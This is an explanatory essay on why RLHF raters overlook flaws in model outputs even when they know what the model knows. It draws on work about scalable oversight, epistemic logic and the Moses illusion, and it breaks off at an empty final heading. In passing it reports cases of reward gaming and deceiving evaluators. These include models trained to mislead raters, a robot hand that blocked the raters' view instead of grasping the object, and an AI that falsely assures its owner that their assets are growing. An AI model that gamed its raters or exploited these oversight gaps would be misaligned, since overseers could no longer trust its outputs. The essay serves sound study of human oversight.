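# Why raters can miss flaws in a model's outputs even when they know everything the model knows

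## How raters judge a model's outputs

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This lets it continue almost any passage, but that is different from answering a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then moved on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

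Much of that further training uses ratings. Raters judge a model's outputs for training or testing, and can be paid workers, specialists, users or other models. In testing, ratings help developers decide which of two models is better. In training, ratings have a more lasting effect because developers change the model so that its outputs get better ratings, and a rater's mistake can become part of the model's behaviour. The best-known method of training on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

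### From a rating to a changed model

RLHF begins with the developer sampling two or more answers from the model for each prompt in a set. Lambert stresses that the answers should come from the model in training or a closely related model, because models have different tendencies and ratings of one model's tendencies carry over less well to another.

Raters then judge the answers, most often by choosing between two of them. When several people judge the same answer, the developer combines their verdicts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this as a separate step in the process.

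Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so the developer next builds a reward model: a model that learns to predict raters' verdicts and can then score any new answer. It is usually a copy of the language model itself, altered to give out a single number. For comparisons, the usual recipe (the Bradley–Terry model) ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

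$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If one answer leads by one point, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices raters made.

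In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) defines the target as the average score plus a regulariser, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In practice, developers repeat the whole loop. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

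In this loop, information about correctness comes only from the raters. If they approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score that kind highly, and nothing else in the optimisation corrects the error.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a variant of RLHF, drops the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the recorded choices, but it still relies on raters to make them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differs more, because a program checks the output, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer training sequence that also includes verifiable rewards. Ratings therefore matter most for work that no program can check, such as medical advice or a long summary.

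Having raters judge a model's outputs relies on the intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Lambert gives this as a reason why preference data works so well, and Casper and colleagues list the relative ease of recognising good behaviour among the method's strengths.

### Who rates, and what is on the screen

Some raters are crowd workers. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform with a pool of workers for AI tasks.

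AI developers also pay for large numbers of specialists. Mercor, a start-up that supplies them, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as companies in the same business. It describes the work as a series of self-contained "tasks" in which a contractor evaluates, corrects or writes material for a model.

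Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, is one of Mercor's specialists. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how she asks the model questions based on cases from her own practice, some worded as a patient would ask them and others in the jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, which they create after consulting others in their field. Chiao said that the model sometimes gives answers she would not have thought of. But the faults she listed (answers that could mislead, could alarm, or are "not quite safe") are the sort physicians can recognise with knowledge they already have.

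Users also rate outputs, often in passing. Many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown two replies and asked the user to choose. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. Lambert notes that companies vary in whether they train on these ratings or only use them to compare models.

The remaining raters are models. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, and one AI verdict less than a cent. These AI graders increasingly work from rubrics too. Lambert reprints one for grading answers to a prompt that asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include that the answer must contain exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and its softer principles include avoiding irrelevant detail. A language model often writes the rubric as well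 as applying it. How much of the rating behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human verdicts are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI verdicts are consistent but biased. If so, replacing people with AI graders could mean that raters miss the same kind of flaw every time, rather than missing various flaws at random.

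A rating task is usually simple. In an early interface from Anthropic, a worker held a conversation with a model and compared two possible replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one to strongly favouring the other, with no midpoint for a tie. The developers trained the reward model only on which reply the worker preferred, not on how strongly. Other interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or ask for a score from 1 to 5 on a single answer. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes yes/no verdicts and free-text comments on how the model could improve.

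Research studies tend to ask for more explicit verdicts. Shi and colleagues showed raters one item at a time and asked for an answer and a confidence level, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters a long passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, they saw a programming problem and a model's program, and could write test cases and run the program before giving a verdict.

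As Lambert points out, the answer that wins a comparison need not be correct. Both answers may be wrong, and a rater who picks the less flawed one has done the job properly. But the rating records only which answer won, not the flaws it still has.

### Counting the flaws that get through

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 40 of them flawed, and raters approve 18 of the flawed ones. The false approval rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters approve, here 18 out of 40, or 45%. Some papers, including the one by Wen and colleagues, call it the false positive rate. The table adds invented figures for the sound outputs.

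| | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Sound outputs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The false approval rate is easy to confuse with two other figures in the same table. The first is overall accuracy, which is 76% because the raters were right about 76 outputs in 100. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well raters catch flaws, since a rater who approved everything without reading would be 60% accurate and have a false approval rate of 100%. The second is the share of approved outputs that were flawed, which is 18 of 72, or 25%. This share depends heavily on how often the model errs. If the model improved and only 10 outputs in 100 had flaws, the share would fall even if the raters had become no better at spotting them. A low false approval rate doesn't show that a rater is useful either, because a rater who rejects everything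 has a rate of zero but also rejects every good output.

The measured rate at which raters miss flaws varies greatly with the task. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF. In one task from Shi and colleagues, raters judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by AI agents. Without AI help, they misjudged 10.3% of the unsafe plans, counting the most common verdict of three people as the answer.

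To fill in such a table, researchers have to know which outputs are flawed. A gold label is the verdict they treat as correct, and they get it in several ways. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used panels of three to five people who had worked without a time limit. For the programs, they ran a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used multiple-choice questions with existing answer keys. Other researchers plant an error deliberately so that they know where it is.

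Gold labels can be wrong, so a study can mark a rater wrong when the label is at fault. Shi and colleagues looked at more than forty candidate datasets and required labels from experts or curated answer keys that were at least 90% accurate. That standard still allows up to 10% of the labels to be wrong, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few percentage points.

Ordinary rating has no gold labels. Wen and colleagues describe the untimed expert verdict as too expensive for training or evaluation at scale, and a company that already had the correct verdict on an output would not need to pay for a rating of it. The company can, however, cheaply check whether its raters agree with each other.

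Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for a full check of the output. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between different raters' verdicts, but only 0.49 between raters' verdicts and the full tests. If the raters had made mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared). The higher correlation suggests that raters tended to misjudge the same programs. A majority vote removes scattered mistakes but does little about shared ones, and when every rater misses a flaw, their verdicts are the same as they would be for a sound output.

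### Two senses of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the field of research on how to judge AI outputs well when direct human judgement is weak or costly. The term has come to refer to two rather different problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the problem as one of limited supervision. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the developer would reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the developer relies on quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on the quick checks but badly on the careful inspection. The research problem was to make good use of a small number of careful inspections, for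 instance by learning which quick checks predict their results and under what conditions.

This example doesn't require the robot to know more than the user, who knows what dirt is and could lift the rug. Casper and colleagues define scalable oversight in this sense, as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth.

Later accounts focus instead on models that may be more capable than the people supervising them. Bowman and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Google DeepMind researcher Bridgers (2024) says that standard alignment work assumes people can more or less evaluate what a model does, while scalable oversight prepares for models that surpass their supervisors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) use the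 term "amplified oversight" for the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise systems even as these surpass human experts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both the 2016 and 2022 definitions, and reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

The two problems overlap more than their definitions suggest. To study how people might supervise a superior model before such models existed, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is better at a task than its supervisors but worse than experts. One of their two tasks was a set of specialised exam questions that required knowledge most participants lacked. The other was a set of questions about short stories, which any educated reader of English could have answered after reading the story. The researchers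 put participants at a disadvantage on this task by giving them too little time to read the whole story.

Even so, the later sense has shaped how people talk about the reliability of ratings. Shi and colleagues write that human feedback may become unreliable when models begin to surpass the people supervising them, though they also blame the limits of human cognition under time pressure. One could easily infer the converse, that ratings can be trusted as long as the model has not surpassed its raters. That inference is sound only if ratings are reliable when the model knows no more than the rater.

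## What equal knowledge means and why it seems to be enough

To test that inference, one has to say exactly when a model knows no more than its rater. Let $M$ be the set of facts the model can draw on for a given output, and $R$ the set of facts the rater either remembers or has in front of them. Knowledge parity holds when

$$M \subseteq R$$

which means that the model can use no fact that the rater lacks. Despite the name, the two sets need not be equal, and the rater may know a great deal more.

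### A lease and its summary

Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a 12-page lease, and a rater with the full lease on screen judges the summary. Clause 4, on page 3, lets the tenant leave after six months by giving two months' notice. Clause 19, on page 10, removes that right from any tenant who has paid rent more than 14 days late. The summary includes the terms of clause 4 but omits the late-rent exception in clause 19, and the rater approves it.

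The rater's knowledge in this case could include three things: facts they remember, such as what a notice period is; the document they have at hand, including pages they have not yet read; and conclusions they draw. A rater who reads clause 19 together with clause 4 and compares the result with the summary may conclude that the summary is wrong for a tenant who has paid late. Parity covers remembered facts and documents at hand but not conclusions. If it included conclusions, a rater with parity might already know that the summary is wrong, and there would be no missed flaw to explain.

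Here, a rater counts as knowing everything in the lease, including pages they haven't read. This is broader than the everyday sense of "know", in which a person who hasn't read page 10 doesn't know what clause 19 says. The broader sense fits the question because once the developer has supplied the whole lease, more information cannot fix the rating.

It is harder to say what the model knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, deliberately uses a very broad notion of knowledge, which can include even an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. Nobody could list everything a model knows in that sense, so comparing lists of facts can rarely confirm that a rater knows as much as the model. An easier way to make their knowledge equal is to choose tasks where the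 prompt contains everything a good answer needs.

Raters now rarely know everything the model knows when the question is open-ended. Frontier models know more than most raters in many fields, and Jain and colleagues say people already find it challenging to check the facts in AI outputs. Equal knowledge is most likely in tasks such as summarising a supplied document, answering questions about a passage or writing a program to a given specification. Even in these tasks, the model may know a relevant detail that the rater doesn't. If the model knew of a housing law that made clause 19 void and used it in the summary, a rater who had never heard of that law would be at a disadvantage.

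### The argument from equal knowledge

Why would anyone expect a rater with parity to catch the mistake in the lease summary? People seldom spell out the reasoning, but it needs three premises:

1. What the rater knows is enough to establish the flaw.
2. Whoever knows some facts can reach whatever follows from them.
3. Whoever can reach a verdict will reach it when rating.

Together these premises imply that the rater will judge the summary flawed. In the lease example, clauses 4 and 19 show that the summary is wrong. The rater has both clauses and can therefore work this out, so by the argument the rater will do so and reject the summary. The logic is valid, so if raters with parity do miss flaws, at least one premise must be false.

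### When neither knows

Parity does not even guarantee that the rater knows enough to establish the flaw. It requires only that the rater know what the model knows, and both may be ignorant of the same fact. Suppose the city has just passed a law that lets every tenant leave after six months, whatever the lease says. A summary that tells late payers they cannot leave would then be wrong. If neither the model nor the rater has heard of the law, parity holds, but the rater cannot find the error by studying the lease.

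A model that knew nothing would have parity with every rater, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Something similar sometimes happens in practice, when a language model writes something it has no grounds for, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist. A rater who cannot look the case up cannot refute it, so the false claim gets past the rater even though the model knows nothing that the rater does not.

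Raters need more information to catch errors like these, but not to catch the mistake in the lease summary. If someone put clause 19 next to clause 4, the rater would agree that the summary was wrong, and everything needed to see this was already on the screen. The mistake is an overlooked flaw, which is one that the rater misses but recognizes once someone points it out, without learning any new fact. By definition, the rater knows enough to recognize an overlooked flaw, so one of the other two premises must be false.

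### Logical omniscience

The premise that anyone who knows some facts can reach whatever follows from them is familiar in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. The standard approach, which goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, represents an agent's knowledge by a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things might be given the agent's information. The agent knows a statement if it is true in all of those worlds.

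This definition gives an odd result when applied to the lease. A rater who has read all 12 pages can rule out every world in which the lease lacks clause 4 or clause 19. In all the worlds that remain, both clauses apply, so a tenant who has paid late cannot leave early. According to the definition, the rater already knows this and has no reasoning left to do.

The general rule is

$$(K\varphi \wedge K(\varphi \Rightarrow \psi)) \Rightarrow K\psi$$

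where $K\varphi$ means that the agent knows $\varphi$. If the agent knows $\varphi$, and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, then the agent knows $\psi$. The rule holds because if $\varphi$ and the implication are both true in every world the agent considers possible, $\psi$ must be true in all of them too. One can apply the rule again and again, so the agent knows even the most remote consequences of what they know. The agent also knows every logical truth, however complicated, since logical truths hold in every possible world.

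No real person knows everything that follows from what they know. Logicians call this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience, and according to *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, Hintikka first observed and named it in 1962. Halpern and Pucella give examples of fields where it matters in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. In computer security, an attacker may have a large number but lack the computation to find its factors, even though the number alone determines them. In game theory, players may have all the facts they need to find an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) but still find it too difficult to compute.

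Several logicians responded by dividing knowledge or belief into two kinds. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separated explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from the explicit ones. Levesque wanted a better and less computationally demanding foundation for computer systems that store and use knowledge. *Logic of Awareness for Nested Knowledge* (2024) describes implicit knowledge as the best an agent could do if she were omniscient. In these terms, the rater knows only implicitly that the lease summary is wrong, but must know it explicitly to rate the summary correctly.

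*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) extends Levesque's logic and adds a logic of awareness, in which an agent must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. In the version Halpern and Pucella present, an agent knows $\varphi$ only if $\varphi$ is true in every world the agent considers possible and the agent is aware of $\varphi$. A rater who never wonders whether late rent affects the right to leave fails the awareness condition, even though the answer follows from the lease.

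Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic of local reasoning. It treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict one another. This logic fits a rater who accepts clause 4 while reading page 3, accepts clause 19 while reading page 10, and never considers the two together.

Halpern and Pucella also review an approach that lets the agent treat logically impossible worlds as possible. For example, the rater might consider possible a world where the lease contains both clauses and yet every tenant can leave after six months. Another approach, algorithmic knowledge, makes knowledge depend on a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" when the agent considers a statement. The agent knows the statement only if the procedure returns "Yes", and "?" means that the agent cannot work out the answer. Algorithmic knowledge seems the closest match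 for rating, because it ties what a person knows to the work they can do. It also shows a weakness of rating forms that offer only "approve" and "reject", since a rater whose honest answer is "?" still has to choose one of them.

These logics give good reason to reject the premise, but they do little to predict which conclusions people will miss. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that each of the approaches they review can describe an agent who knows exactly the statements on any given finite list. The theorem requires allowing for an agent who considers no world possible. An approach that can describe any pattern of misses does not predict a particular one. Logicians have not settled on a solution either. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail, and that a third, from Cresswell, can avoid some of its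 bad consequences only by becoming a model that represents knowledge as a set of sentences.

The premise leaves out checking ability, the skill and computation needed to work out from known facts that an output is flawed. A rater can have every relevant fact and too little checking ability, just as the attacker can have the number without its factors.

### From ability to verdict

Checking the lease doesn't take much skill. Most people who read English well could find clause 19 and answer correctly if asked directly whether paying rent late affects the right to leave. So the weaker premise here is probably that whoever can reach a verdict will reach it when rating. A rater who has the facts and the skill to use them might still skim the last few pages, or stop after seeing that the summary matches clause 4. They might be tired, or see no reason to be careful with a rating that nobody will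 review. The time and money available for each rating also limit how much of the lease they can read.

People who study the oversight of deployed AI systems also treat motivation and attention as separate from understanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says an effective overseer must understand the system ("epistemic access"), have the power to affect what happens ("causal power"), and be willing and able to do the job diligently and attentively ("fitting intentions"). Research on how people make decisions with AI has concentrated on understanding, and the paper describes the design of the overseer's work as a neglected part of the problem.

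European law makes a similar division. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) compares its conditions for effective oversight with the EU's AI Act, which regulates high-risk AI systems. Some of the Act's requirements concern understanding, such as the ability to interpret a system's output correctly. Others concern what the paper calls causal power and self-control, such as the ability to disregard or override an output. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. That requirement would be unnecessary if people who could interpret an output correctly always did so. The Act is about people who oversee systems in use, while raters mostly judge outputs for training and testing, but in either job a person can understand an output and still judge it carelessly.

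### The case for parity

One could accept all this and still make the weaker claim that equal knowledge is enough in principle to catch flaws, because a rater who has all the facts and takes enough care will find any flaw that follows from them. This condition excludes flaws that come from shared ignorance. On this view, the three premises describe an ideal rater, and real raters get closer to that ideal as their working conditions improve.

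The lease example supports this defence. A lease with 25 clauses has only 300 pairs of clauses, so a patient rater who compared every pair would eventually reach clauses 4 and 19. Researchers rely on much the same idea when they use untimed verdicts as gold labels, as Wen and colleagues did for their reading questions. The defence also explains why overlooking a flaw differs from lacking the knowledge to recognise it. Extra care would help a rater who had missed clause 19, but a rater could not learn about a new city law by rereading the lease.

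The difficulty is what "enough care" means. If it means whatever it takes to find the flaw, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about actual raters. If it means an amount of time and effort that people could really give, the claim can be tested, and some evidence counts against it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people evaluated summaries written by a model trained for that task. They had unlimited time to look for errors, yet they missed over half of the critical ones. This shows that removing the time limit is not always enough, though it does not refute the defence outright, since people with unlimited time can still stop early. For some other outputs, a complete check would take more time and effort than anyone could give.

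Raters' ability to detect flaws in principle is even less reassuring in RLHF, because training uses the verdicts they gave, whether or not a more careful reading would have changed them.

### How AI researchers divide the causes

Casper and colleagues classify the problems of RLHF by how one could solve them. A tractable problem is one that developers could reasonably address within RLHF by using better methods. A fundamental problem is one that they could fully overcome only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Four of the problems they discuss concern the difficulty of good oversight:

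| Cause of bad ratings | Casper and colleagues' classification | Can it occur under knowledge parity? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Yes |
| Information missing from what the rater sees | Tractable | Only if the model lacks it too |
| Tasks that people cannot judge well | Fundamental | Yes |
| Outputs that mislead the rater | Fundamental | Yes |

Their example of missing information is a robotic hand trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, so they could not tell whether the hand was at the object or just in front of it. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. The raters did not have equal knowledge, because the images left out the depth information they needed.

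Casper and colleagues add that limits on time, attention or care can lead to "effective partial observability" even when the rater has full information. A rater who never reads page 10 of the lease is no better placed than one whose copy ends at page 9. Supplying the missing pages would help only the second rater. The first needs a reason or an opportunity to read the full copy.

In discussing tasks that people cannot judge well, they directly contradict the idea that equal knowledge is enough, writing that people can still give poor feedback "even given perfect information and extended time". Besides the experiment on summaries, they cite research by Perry and colleagues (2022) in which people missed security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants. This is weaker evidence that people miss flaws despite equal knowledge, because some programmers may not have known that the code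 was dangerous and so missed the vulnerabilities through ignorance rather than carelessness.

The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. They call simple mistakes tractable because developers can clearly reduce them, even though nobody can eliminate them. It is also hard to tell from a wrong rating which problem caused it. The people who missed errors in the summaries may have found the task too hard or stopped looking for errors.

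The causes can also be divided by what evaluators lack. They may lack the expertise to judge an output, or the time to read and understand it. Or their observations may be so incomplete that unlimited time and expertise would not be enough. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concentrates on incomplete observation, and gives the example of an AI system that manages a person's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are gaining value.

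In the paper's mathematical model, the evaluator sees an observation $o$ instead of the full course of events $s$. The evaluator forms a belief about which courses of events could have produced the observation, and judges by the value they expect:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

Here $G(s')$ is the true value of a possible course of events $s'$, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to $s'$ after seeing $o$. If the observation reveals everything, the evaluator gives probability 1 to what really happened, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ equals the true value $G(s)$. Complete information leads to a correct estimate in this model because the model assumes that the evaluator can competently judge whatever they see. In the lease example, the information is complete but the rater judges it wrongly. The model could still describe a rater who skips page 10 if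 we treated that page as unobserved and supposed that the rater guesses its likely contents.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) fits the lease example more closely because it distinguishes the features that AI behaviour has from the features that a person believes it has. A person correctly understands the behaviour when the two match. A rater with the entire lease can still believe that the summary has a feature it lacks, such as accuracy about when the tenant may leave. The paper considers dealing with such errors by either helping people until they understand all of the behaviour correctly or using only the behaviour they already understand. The second approach works in the paper's model if those cases are varied enough to determine how the rest should score.

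Google DeepMind's standard for good feedback also goes beyond equal knowledge. Shah and colleagues want feedback on a superhuman AI's output to be as good as a person could give if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision. Understanding all the reasons alone requires more than having all the facts, because the reasons can include conclusions the AI has drawn and even patterns, learned from data, that nobody can easily put into words.

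The lease example shows why reflection has to be a separate requirement. Suppose the model left out clause 19 by accident. A rater could then understand everything that led the model to write the summary and find no sign of the flaw, because clause 19 played no part in that process. To find the flaw, the rater would still have to compare the summary with the lease. Shah and colleagues were mainly concerned with AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They leave honest mistakes out of their plan because, they argue, ordinary safety practices such as testing can greatly reduce the risk.

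One of their examples is still much like the lease, but larger. An AI writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers have the whole contract and the training to understand it, but checking that it does what the people who requested it intended would take so long that rating even one contract would be prohibitively expensive.

Shah and colleagues expect future AI systems to surpass their human judges in reasoning and persuasiveness as well as in knowledge. Researchers studying oversight often imitate this gap by hiding information, for instance by showing the judge only short quotations from a story that the AI has read in full. Shah and colleagues note that this leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. Such experiments measure how well people judge when they lack information. To measure how often people overlook flaws they are able to recognise, researchers have to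 give them all the material.

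## Why raters overlook errors they know enough to recognise

Psychologists have studied such lapses since 1981, mostly with facts that people carry in memory. In the standard experiment, a person knows a fact, reads a sentence that contradicts it and accepts the sentence anyway. They miss the contradiction through a failure of attention. More time or information would not obviously help, because they have read every word and already know the truth. A rater can miss a flaw in the same way, even after reading the whole sentence that contains it.

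### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though many of them know that it was Noah who took the animals in the Bible. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this "Moses illusion". Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated it in 1981, warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants who had the relevant knowledge still answered the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time.

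Erickson and Mattson then made the error easier to see. They put the wrong name at the start of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people whether it was true or false, which is closer to what a rater does. This roughly halved the rate of misses, but people still missed 26.5% of the errors, even though they were judging a single short claim with the error in its first word.

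People often miss distortions in a question even when they know the relevant fact. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 online workers 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. The options always included "This question can't be answered in this form" and "Don't know". Afterwards, the workers answered a direct question about each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark, and got 73% right. They had missed 54% of the distortions overall, and 52% when the researchers counted only facts that a worker knew. The 52% corresponds to the false approval rate of raters who have the necessary knowledge.

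There is evidence against the idea that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. Reder and Kusbit told one group to answer literally and another to ignore small inconsistencies. If people usually noticed the error and chose to overlook it, the literal task should have been easier, since it skips the step of overlooking. But participants made fewer errors and responded faster when told to ignore inconsistencies. The multiple-choice format also counts against politeness, because it offered a correct answer to every distorted question.

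People might also miss errors because they don't care enough to read closely. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this in two experiments with 613 students. Some received only a flat payment, while others also gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost as much for each wrong one. Across both experiments, students on flat pay fell for 8.9 of 20 distorted questions on average, and those with the most at stake fell for 7.8. The effect was statistically significant only in the first experiment. Students with money at stake did not give more correct answers, but they chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing. Low motivation therefore seems to explain only a small part of the illusion.

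Psychologists use the term knowledge neglect for people's failure to notice errors they know enough to recognise (Marsh and Umanath, *Knowledge Neglect*, 2014). Vanderbilt University's *Fact or fake* (2020) describes a study in which Duke undergraduates missed 41% of such errors. The study included only students who later showed that they knew the correct fact.

Testing people's knowledge after the task can be misleading, because the task itself can damage that knowledge. In *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010), people who failed to detect an error became more likely to use it when they answered later general knowledge questions. Someone who knew about Noah beforehand could therefore answer "Moses" afterwards and seem never to have known. Bottoms and colleagues conclude that typical analyses probably underestimate the illusion. Similarly, a rater who overlooks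 a false claim in one output may be less likely to catch it in the next.

### Matching part of a sentence to memory

Reder and Cleeremans proposed the leading explanation of the illusion, partial matching. On this account, someone reading the question recalls a story about an ark and pairs of animals. The reader compares only parts of the question with the story and, if enough of them fit, answers without checking the rest. "Moses" barely weakens the match because he, like Noah, is a major figure in the Bible.

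Several findings fit this account. The illusion grows stronger as the wrong name gets closer in meaning or sound to the right one, and as more of the other words match the true version. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion vanished. Speckmann and Unkelbach also favour partial matching, but they doubt that people match partially just to save effort, because money made so little difference. They suggest that the matching words can trigger the answer "two" even in someone trying to get it right.

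If partial matching also happens when people rate AI outputs, raters will most easily miss small departures from something true, such as a lease summary that states a tenant's right correctly but omits its one exception. They would easily catch an absurd error, like Nixon on the Ark. Language models learn to produce likely text, so many of their errors are probably small departures, such as a wrong date or name in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

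Expertise helps to some extent. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether people still overlook errors in their own field, and Speckmann and Unkelbach summarise the result as a weaker illusion among experts. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite a study by Song and Schwarz in which people caught more errors when the text was harder to process. Language models usually write smoothly, so raters may catch fewer errors in their outputs.

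All these experiments used short questions or statements about general knowledge, whereas a rater often has a source document to consult. But the document helps only if the rater checks it, and a rater who has noticed nothing odd has little reason to. The experiments are good evidence that people can read a false claim and miss the error, but the 52% miss rate for trivia questions is a poor guide to the rate for long reports.

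### When a familiar claim seems true

Repetition can also make people accept claims they know enough to reject. In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, participants read some statements, then judge the truth of a second set that mixes statements they have already seen with new ones. On average, they rate the repeated statements as more true. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth.

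The illusory truth effect is well established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. However, these studies typically use statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know, so most of the evidence concerns people who lack the relevant knowledge.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a statement increased people's belief in it, whether or not they knew the relevant fact. Researchers had generally assumed that knowledge prevented this effect, so that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would persuade nobody who knew better.

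They also compared two accounts of how people reach a verdict. In the fluency-first account, a person who finds a statement easy to process calls it true without searching memory. In the knowledge-first account, a person searches memory and relies on fluency only if the search fails. Let $K$ be the chance of retrieving the relevant fact, $F$ the chance of relying on fluency, and $G$ the chance of guessing "true" when neither settles the matter. The chance of calling a false statement true is then

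$$P_{\text{fluency first}} = F + (1-F)(1-K)G$$

$$P_{\text{knowledge first}} = (1-K)\,[F + (1-F)G]$$

Suppose a person retrieves the fact 90% of the time, answers "true" on half of their guesses, and repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.2. In the fluency-first account, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises from 14.5% to 24%. In the knowledge-first account, it rises only from 5.5% to 6%. Knowing the truth therefore protects much better if the knowledge-first account is right.

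Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first account fitted their data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) modified the models, reanalysed seven existing datasets, and found that the two accounts did about equally well. In its first experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods, and falsehoods so implausible that people could be sure of rejecting them. Repetition increased belief least for the implausible falsehoods, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. Only the knowledge-first account fitted these results well. In a second experiment, with 126 students, a hint about the relevant fact made people much better at telling truth from falsehood but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

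Knowledge therefore seems to weaken the effect without always removing it. Focusing on accuracy may also help, since *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports no effect when people do so. A rater's job is to judge accuracy, so repetition may matter less in rating than in casual reading. It could still matter when a rater chooses answers mainly for style, or sees the same false claim in many outputs from one model.

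### Telling flaws apart and deciding to reject

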